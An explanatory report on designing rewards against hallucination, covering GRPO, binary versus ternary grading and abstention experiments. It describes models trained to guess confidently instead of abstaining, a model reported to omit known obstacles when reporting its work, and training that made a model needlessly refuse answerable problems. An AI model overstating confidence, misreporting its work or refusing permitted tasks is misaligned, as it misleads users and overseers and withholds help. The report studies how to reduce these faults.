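# Designing reward and corrective feedback for AI systems' false or unjustified outputs

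## What counts as a false or unjustified output, and how does feedback change a model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Pretraining on a very large body of text mostly determines this distribution. Developers then adjust it in post-training, where people or programs judge the model's outputs and a training procedure turns those judgements into small changes to the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. Developers also try to remove hallucinations at this stage, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements. How well this works depends on exactly what they penalise, since a statement can be false, unsupported or both.

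Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates: "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

If a fourth attempt had given the right date, the answer would have been true, but the model would have had no better grounds for it than for the other three. So whether an answer is true and whether the model had adequate support for stating it are separate questions.

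| Kalai's birthday | Adequate support | No adequate support |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The prompt contains a reliable biography, and the model copies the date from it. | The model has no information, picks a date in autumn and happens to hit the right one. |
| **False** | The prompt contains a normally reliable staff page with a misprint, and the model copies the wrong date. | The model has no information and outputs "03-07". |

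A false output states something untrue, whatever the model's grounds for it. An unjustified output lacks adequate support in evidence, reasoning or reliable knowledge, even if it is true. The bottom-right cell shows what DeepSeek-V3 did, and the other three are made-up examples.

A grader with only an answer key can check whether an answer is correct, but not whether it is justified. It therefore gives full marks to a lucky guess and penalises an answer copied faithfully from a source with a misprint. Rewarding lucky guesses matters little for questions about birthdays, where a blind guess is right about once in 365 tries. On a yes/no question, a blind guess is right half the time, so the grader rewards half of all groundless answers.

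Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a practical example of the bottom-left cell in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for hallucination. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked for the most recent Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo, 2021. By late 2024 that answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it matches the training data. They don't call it a hallucination, partly because the remedy is different. The model needs newer information, which training it to say "I don't know" more often would not provide. In their reverse case, a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document. "Paris" is true of the world but is a hallucination by their definition, because it contradicts the document.

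Other researchers define hallucination differently. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, though they mention the common alternative of output not grounded in the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, add "procedural hallucination" for the top-right cell, where every statement is correct but the model reached it by flawed reasoning or without evidence. Two developers who both report a lower hallucination rate may therefore have counted different cells. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that popular benchmarks such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA measure some form of factual accuracy, but that researchers generally haven't established whether a given model's training data contained the answers. A wrong answer on these benchmarks could therefore belong in either cell of the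 bottom row.

### What could justify a model's answer

Philosophers have long held that knowledge requires more than true belief, and justification is a common candidate for the additional requirement. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models and lists several possible forms of justification: citations to sources, a written-out logical derivation, a trace back to the training data, or a probability from a well-calibrated model. The paper leaves open which of these are valid. Three senses of justification matter most to a developer designing feedback.

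One is support from supplied documents. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a news article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, but the model's summary states that it exceeded them. A grader can catch this without knowing anything about the company. But the grader will also accept an output that repeats an error in the document, such as the misprinted birthday.

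An answer can also be justified by the validity of the steps that lead to it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a model that recommended vectorising a program (making it process several numbers at once), reasoning that this would reduce cache misses, the delays when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program did run faster, but not for that reason. A grader that measured only speed would have given the model full credit. Checking the steps catches the fault, but it requires judging every step and does not protect against a false premise at the start.

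The remaining sense is calibration, which means that confidence matches reliability. If a model states 70% confidence on a large set of answers, about 70% of them should be correct. Calibration doesn't require reasons, so it suits systems that may not have any to give. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can transmit knowledge reliably without access to the reasons that make it well founded. Calibration also applies to assertions with no stated confidence level. *The Polite Liar* (2025) uses the example of a system that tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data. The prediction may well be correct, but the system is at fault for expressing a certainty that nothing supports.

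In ordinary use, an answer can be justified in one of these senses but not another. A model that names capital cities correctly 99% of the time, signals about that much confidence and cites nothing does well on calibration but fails on documents. A careful derivation from a wrong figure passes on steps but produces a falsehood. A developer therefore has to choose which sense of "justified" to use before training a model with rewards for justified answers.

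Even the document standard requires a choice about which source to treat as true. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where he lives, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues observe that a researcher who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might not. They propose that every evaluation specify what it treats as the true state of the world, which part of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. This would make it much clearer what a model's answers are being checked against. It doesn't settle whether an answer is justified, because on their definition an output hallucinates only if it contains a false claim, and the lucky birthday answer contains none. The survey's "procedural" category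 does cover that answer, but applying it means showing that nothing in the training data supports the answer, which is hard to do for a corpus of trillions of words.

Developers tend to want several of these things together. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, which describes how its models are intended to behave, lists avoiding factual errors, avoiding reasoning errors and expressing uncertainty. A reward has to combine such aims into a single number, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each when they conflict.

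Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models form no beliefs, and that true and false continuations are draws from the same distribution, with nothing inside the system to distinguish them. If so, it seems odd to fault a model for lacking grounds. But feedback doesn't require the model to have beliefs. *The Polite Liar* proposes judging the output as an assertion, without reference to the model's mind, and a grader can inspect documents, written steps and hit rates from outside. The claim that nothing inside the system separates truth from falsehood also looks too strong, because Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's internal activations contained signals that predicted whether its answers were accurate.

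### How a score becomes a change in behaviour

Engineers call the model being trained the "policy", meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. Feedback shifts those probabilities. Different forms of feedback carry different information.

With supervised examples, a person (or another model) writes the answer that the model being trained should have given, and training raises the probability of that text, token by token. For the birthday question, the written answer might be "I don't know". The written answer can reflect knowledge the model lacks. A writer who looks up Kalai's birthday and writes the correct date trains the model to output a date it had no grounds for, and perhaps to produce dates for other people too. Bang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning a model on new facts encouraged hallucination.

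A rater gives a preference label by looking at two outputs and recording which is better. This doesn't require a reference answer. People can't rate every output a training run produces, so developers collect many such labels and fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs raters prefer. Its score serves as the reward, the number that training uses to make similar outputs more or less likely. Because a preference label only compares outputs, a rater who must choose between two invented birthdays will pick one, and the reward model then learns whatever made that one more appealing.

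When a program can check the answer to a question, developers can use reinforcement learning with a verifier instead of raters. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if the output's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Under this binary reward, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

Whatever the source of the reward, something has to convert it into a parameter change. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, applied at larger scale to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G outputs from the policy and scores each one. Output *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, then gets an advantage:

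$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An output's advantage is its score minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on the size of each update.

Suppose a model samples four answers, one correct and three wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58.

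If all four answers are wrong, all four rewards are 0, every numerator is 0, and the reward produces no update. A binary reward therefore does not discourage errors on a question that the model always gets wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that a group whose rewards are nearly all the same contributes almost nothing to training, however many of its outputs were wrong.

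The advantages also don't depend on how far apart the two rewards are. If the correct answer scores 1 and the wrong ones score −100, the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58, because the spread of the scores grows by the same factor as their distances from the mean. A harsher penalty changes the advantages only when a group contains outputs with at least three different scores, such as a correct answer, a wrong one and an abstention.

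An advantage is always relative to the group. Suppose a reward model scores four false answers 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, perhaps because the first reads better. The first answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the correct answer got above.

Basic GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token of an output. If a biography has forty accurate sentences and one invented date, training raises or lowers the probability of all of it together. *DeepSeekMath* tests a variant with a process reward, which scores each reasoning step separately, so a token's advantage depends on the scores of its own step and the steps after it.

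Most versions add a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's score for moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of this stage of training. Developers use it because reward models are imperfect, and a policy that optimises one too hard drifts toward outputs that score well without being good. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In PPO, the older method from which GRPO descends, developers subtract from the reward a fixed weight β times the logarithm of the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability under the reference model. Raising a token's probability from 1% to 10% therefore reduces the reward by β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training objective and leaves the advantage unchanged.

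However, the KL penalty does not depend on whether the model's outputs are true. If the starting model habitually gives dates for birthdays it has no record of, a shift toward "I don't know" is penalized as much as an equally large shift in a bad direction. The penalty is also optional. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which proposes a variant of GRPO, omits it for simplicity and to save memory.

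These methods do make the rewarded behaviour more common. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with 64 sampled outputs per question and β at 0.04 raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the model got better at recognising the problems it couldn't solve.

### What a developer has to decide

Training pushes a policy toward outputs that score highly, so designing the feedback means designing the scores. A developer has to choose whether to judge outputs by truth according to an answer key, faithfulness to a document, sound steps, or honest confidence, and has to set a score for declining to answer. The developer also has to decide whether to score the whole answer, individual claims or reasoning steps, or one component of a larger system, such as a search tool that fetched the wrong page.

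The last choice is how to interpret the score. In the GRPO update, −0.58 is a multiplier that never appears in the text the model processes, and its value doesn't depend on whether the engineer who wrote the reward function felt indignant. Still, people readily hear a penalty as criticism, and a written correction does reach the model as words. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) distinguish whether a belief meets a standard, such as being true or justified, from what an agent ought to believe. They also allow that current AI may have only "belief-like states". A reward function can apply the standard without anyone judging what the system ought to have believed or whether it deserves blame.

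## Why does ordinary training reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages of ordinary training push a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave a date for Adam Kalai's birthday when it could have said it didn't know. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text in which people mostly state facts, so it makes factual claims too, even about things it has no record of. Post-training could correct this, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. They support the claim about pretraining with a theorem, and the claim about post-training with a short calculation and a harder-to-check assumption about how developers choose between models.

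### Why imitating true text still produces errors

Some false outputs repeat falsehoods from the training text, but Kalai and colleagues' theorem applies even if every training text is true. They compare generating a text with classifying one, which means labelling a finished text as valid or erroneous. They show that any language model can also be used as a classifier, and that if the classifier is bad, the model will also generate errors.

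To build the classifier, divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, containing |V| and |E| texts. Label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Then test these labels on a mixture in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Let err_iiv be the share of texts that the classifier mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the probability that the model generates an error. Then:

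$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of 2 comes from how the test weights errors. Errors make up half the test, so each one accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of generating errors as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

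The classifier can also wrongly reject valid texts. The model gives each of these texts a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. If the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does, the rest of the model's below-threshold probability must fall on errors.

The last term, δ, measures how far off that "about as much" is. It is a weak form of miscalibration, and pretraining pushes it toward zero because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, which the theorem permits because such a model has a large δ. So the theorem doesn't imply that every possible system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, attached to a calculator and set to output "I don't know"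 for everything else, would never hallucinate. Such a system would model human text very poorly.

Birthdays are a good test case because nothing else about a person predicts the date. For someone absent from the training text, the classifier can do no better than a coin flip, so err_iiv is 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If text of this kind always gives a date, a calibrated model will be wrong about such people at least about 99.5% of the time.

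Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will encounter people whose birthdays were not in its training data. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears exactly once, perhaps in an obituary. Someone who appeared once could easily not have appeared at all, so the share of one-off statements, here 20%, estimates the chance that the next statement will concern somebody new. From this they derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

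The exact bound for N statements is slightly weaker:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of one-off statements. With 100 million statements and a δ of zero, this guarantees an error rate of about 18%. With only one million it guarantees about 8%. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses the fact that a model's output about an unseen person can't depend on that person's birthday. One can therefore imagine drawing the birthday at random after training has finished, and no training method can beat chance on a date that doesn't exist yet.

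The theorem explains only some errors. It doesn't guarantee errors about capital cities, which appear many times in the data, and models rarely get those wrong. But references to books and articles usually appear several times too, and models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also attribute letter-counting errors to poor models. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

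### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

Under a binary reward, an answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p*, and abstaining scores 0. Over 1,000 questions where a guess has a 10% chance of being correct, a model that always guesses gets about 100 right and 900 wrong. It beats a model that always abstains by about 100 points, because wrong answers lose no points. More generally, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to a binary grader, whatever the model believes about which answer is right.

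Under GRPO, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else trains the model to abstain less. Suppose the policy samples ten answers to a question, of which one is a lucky correct guess, eight are wrong and one is "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of +3 and the other nine get −0.33 each. Training then makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it does the wrong answers. When every answer scores 0, the reward produces no update, so the pressure against abstaining comes from questions the model sometimes gets right. It affects questions the model never gets right only if it generalises to them.

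Kalai and colleagues emphasize evaluations more than rewards. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so a method that reduces errors by making a model abstain can appear to make the model worse. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user chats out of 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer.

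The peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment. It tested four leading models on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, with and without a simple fix in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

| Model | Accuracy, without fix → with fix | Correct minus wrong, without fix → with fix |
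|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer would reject the fix for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it for all of them if they subtracted a point for each wrong answer.

### Does rewarding correctness make models guess more?

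The experiment above compares ways of scoring existing models, whereas Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied the effect of training. They built a set of maths problems that can't be solved because the information given is insufficient or ambiguous, and measured how often models declined to answer before and after reinforcement learning. Standard training cut the refusal rate by 80% or more in some cases, and the models confidently answered the unsolvable problems instead. Making 10% of the training data unanswerable problems largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones.

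This is good evidence for the incentive explanation. If every training problem has an answer, declining to answer can never earn a reward, and adding some problems where declining is right changes the behaviour. It also suggests the damage is fairly easy to repair, at least for the kind of unanswerable question the developer thought to include.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern over a wider range of questions. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with false premises, missing details, outdated information or no known answer. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, even in maths and science, the fields that such training targets. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. This is weaker evidence about the cause than the maths experiment, because models fine-tuned for reasoning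 can differ from their predecessors in more than the reward.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain when it isn't. This suggests that their guessing isn't simply a failure to recognize unanswerable questions. If the finding holds generally, training hasn't erased the information about solvability but has failed to connect it to the words "I can't answer this", as one would expect from a reward that never gives credit for saying them.

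### Learning to invent from supervised examples

A model can also learn to invent facts when no one grades its guesses. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on question-and-answer pairs and varied how many of the answers were new to the model. The models learned new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with what they already knew. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. Kalai and colleagues add that hallucination in this work can fall before it rises, so stopping the training early may avoid some of the harm.

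*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) argues that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its output tends to resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If that data pairs obscure names with exact birthdays, the model learns to give an exact date when it sees an unfamiliar name. It learns to say "I don't know" if that is the answer paired with those names. The guessing comes from pairing unfamiliar questions with confident answers, which developers can change.

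Later work complicates this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) recounts a finding that after a model learns new facts, the words in the answers it learned become more probable even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model taught that one person was born in Lyon might start placing other people there. A habit of answering confidently wouldn't explain this error, because the model is over-generalising from the content of the new fact. The same paper notes that earlier studies mostly tested short questions answered from memory and mixed different types of knowledge together, so the size of the effect in other tasks is less certain.

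*Gradual Learning* (2024) describes research in which fine-tuning a model only on facts it was already likely to get right gave better test accuracy than fine-tuning on everything. This is a problem for developers who hope to fix false outputs by training on the right answers, because the corrections they most want to add are the ones the model doesn't know, and those carry the most risk.

### Is grading the main cause?

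Students have long known from multiple-choice exams that binary scoring rewards guessing, and some national exams have deducted marks for wrong answers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary on the 2025 paper, says that what is new is the claim that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem. The calculation behind that claim does not fully support it.

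Pretrained models hallucinate before anyone has graded them, so grading can't be the origin of hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues accept. The supervised experiments show another source, in post-training, that doesn't depend on grading either. The claim therefore has to be that binary grading is the main reason hallucinations *persist*.

Kalai and colleagues' own data contain some evidence against this. OpenAI's older o4-mini answers 20.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. Its later GPT-5-mini gets 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstains on the rest. OpenAI released the later model despite its lower accuracy, so leaderboards evidently don't stop a developer who wants fewer errors, though they may make such a release less attractive. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy is often the headline figure for SimpleQA, although the test's creators intended otherwise.

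Another reason for doubt is that models still guess too much when told the penalty for errors. In the 2026 experiment, some prompts stated how much credit abstaining would earn, and the models abstained more as the credit rose. But at the two highest settings, equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for each error, all four models scored below zero without the fix. They would have done better by abstaining on every question. So they responded to the incentive but badly overestimated their chances of being right. A defender of the theory could argue that years of binary grading produced this overconfidence, but the experiment can't settle that because it changed the instructions, not the training.

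Models that know more and can search the web have fewer occasions to guess, but the incentive to guess remains. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer. On those questions, a binary grader still rewards guessing over abstaining, however capable the model is.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Rewarding only correctness is enough to suppress abstention, and the maths experiment comes close to showing this directly. It is unknown whether reforming the public benchmarks would remove most of the remaining hallucinations, since that depends on how closely developers follow those benchmarks.

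### What current hallucination rates measure

A "hallucination rate" can mean several things, and the choice of denominator matters a great deal. The SimpleQA results for the two OpenAI models give these rates:

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 21% | 77% |
| questions the model attempted | 57% | 79% |
| questions it didn't answer correctly | 25% | 97% |

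GPT-5-mini looks careful on the first and third measures but fairly unreliable on the second, because more than half of the answers it gives are wrong. Its results also depend on the instructions. When told that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 76.7% of all questions wrongly, up from 20.8%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's under the same instructions.

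In 2026, Live in the Future, a small technology site, reported that GPT-5.5 set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. If that rate is a share of the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, the model answered a little under 40% of all questions wrongly and abstained on very few. The rate can't be a share of all questions, because the model got 57% of them right.

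OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra*, an Arabic-language news report, puts the model's hallucination rate in internal tests at 4.2%, down from 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.5. It adds that OpenAI changed the published figure to 2.0% and then back after the launch. The drop from 12.2% to 4.2% may reflect real progress, but it doesn't show how much more reliable Astra is, because the two rates come from different tests and a model can score a low rate by knowing more, abstaining more or getting easier questions.

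Rates of this kind also don't count faults that involve no false statement. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

Some developers have begun to publish scores that penalise errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, includes a "net score" that adds 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. The SimpleQA results above translate to net scores of −56 per 100 questions for o4-mini and −5 for GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5-mini ranks higher even though o4-mini is more accurate. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, higher than both. Guessing raises the expected net score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues consider this an improvement on binary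 grading but object to using the same cut-off everywhere, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

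## What should a wrong answer cost, and what should "I don't know" earn?

A penalty for wrong answers sets a minimum confidence, below which a model scores better by abstaining. Anthropic's net score takes off one point per error, which puts this cut-off at 50%. To find it for other penalties, suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. This is a ternary reward, with a separate value for each outcome. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

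$$p - \lambda(1-p) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| Points lost per error (λ) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of λ = 3 for wrong answers, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores −1.8 on average, one with a 60% chance scores −0.6, and one with a 90% chance scores +0.6. The 60% answer loses points on average even though it is probably right.

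A developer can also choose the cut-off, *t*, first and then set the penalty to *t*/(1−*t*). Kalai and colleagues give this formula in their 2025 paper, but they list a penalty of 2 for a cut-off of 0.75, where the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model would do best to answer whenever its confidence was above 67%.

The cut-off depends only on the gaps between the three rewards, so rewarding abstention also raises it. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and an abstention earns *a*, the cut-off is (1 + *a*)/2. A reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" therefore sets the same 75% cut-off as λ = 3. This equivalence helps in comparing experiments, since several vary the reward for abstaining and keep the penalty fixed. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) credits the rule to work by Chow from 1970.

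### Who should choose the penalty?

In principle, λ is the harm a wrong answer does divided by the benefit of a right one, each compared with getting no answer. If a correct book reference saves a student 5 minutes and an invented one wastes 20, λ is 4 and the model should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. λ is close to zero for a crossword suggestion, which the solver can check against the grid in seconds, and very large for the weight limit of a lift.

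The developer of a general-purpose model can't know which of these a user will ask about. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, but consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harms. They propose stating the penalty in a test's instructions instead. If models responded properly to such instructions, whoever knows the consequences of an error could choose the penalty, usually the organisation that deploys the model or the person asking. Arguably, the deployer should set a minimum when errors would hurt someone other than the person asking, such as a patient.

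But in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), four leading models still guessed far too often when the prompt stated a high credit for abstaining. For now, a developer who trains with one fixed λ mostly decides for everyone how to weigh wrong answers against abstentions.

### What happens when developers train with a ternary reward

The derivation describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested the simplest version, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. They used GRPO on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, trained both on a set of factual questions called CRAG, and also trained versions with a binary reward for comparison. These are the results for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt:

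| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward halved errors and lowered accuracy by about 4 points. This makes it the better choice for almost any use, since the ternary model scores higher whenever the penalty for an error is more than about 0.2 points. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary version got nearly all of them wrong. The ternary reward doesn't always raise accuracy over the starting model, though. Without documents, Qwen's correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, averaged over four question sets, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

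Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, and concluded that 0 works best. They judged this by a "truthfulness" score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. Those are the same weights as in the reward they favour, so it had an advantage from the start. Scoring the same models at three points per error changes the ranking:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied cut-off | Correct | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
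|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | +3.1 |

The abstention reward of +0.5 is best at λ = 3, as the derivation predicts. So the best reward depends on how bad errors are, and in this experiment training moved the model in the right direction.

It doesn't always do so smoothly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and varied its reward, while a correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

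| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied cut-off | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Neither model ever abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5. This fits the derivation, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and so scores at least as well as abstaining. Jha and colleagues describe rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 as workable, but that range is generous. Granite abstained on every question at 0.3 and on most at 0. Qwen's accuracy at 0.3 was 17 points lower than before training, when tested with the same five options. If each error loses one point, that training gained Qwen nothing (37.7 points per hundred questions, against 38.1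 before). If each error loses three points, the training raised its score from −16.5 to 17.1. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Granite did not learn to abstain on open-ended maths problems when trained with a reward of −0.25. Before training, it had abstained on only 0.03% of these problems. With eight sampled outputs per problem, an abstention would appear in about one group in 400, too rarely for the reward to have much effect. To fix this, Jha and colleagues first used supervised training in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to every problem the model had got wrong. The same reward of −0.25 then produced abstention on 81% of problems and correct answers on 9%. A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning can therefore matter more than the size of the reward.

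### Questions that have no answer

The questions above have answers, even if the model doesn't know them. Others have none, such as a maths problem that asks for *x*² + *y* and never defines *y*. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable problems, drawn from the set that Song, Shi and Zhao built for *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Their reward treats the two kinds of problem differently. Leaving out a point for correct formatting, it is:

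| Output | Problem has an answer | Problem has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", and correctly identifies what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" only | −1 | 0.3 |

A smaller model checks whether the explanation matches a reference, so most of the credit for abstaining comes from telling the user something they can act on, such as that the problem never defines *y*.

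Liang and colleagues then varied the penalty for refusing a problem that does have an answer:

| Penalty for needless refusal | Correct, on answerable problems | Refused, on answerable problems | Refused, on unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

With no penalty, the model refused more than a third of the problems it should have attempted. The full penalty brought that rate nearly back to its starting level and kept most of the refusals on unanswerable problems.

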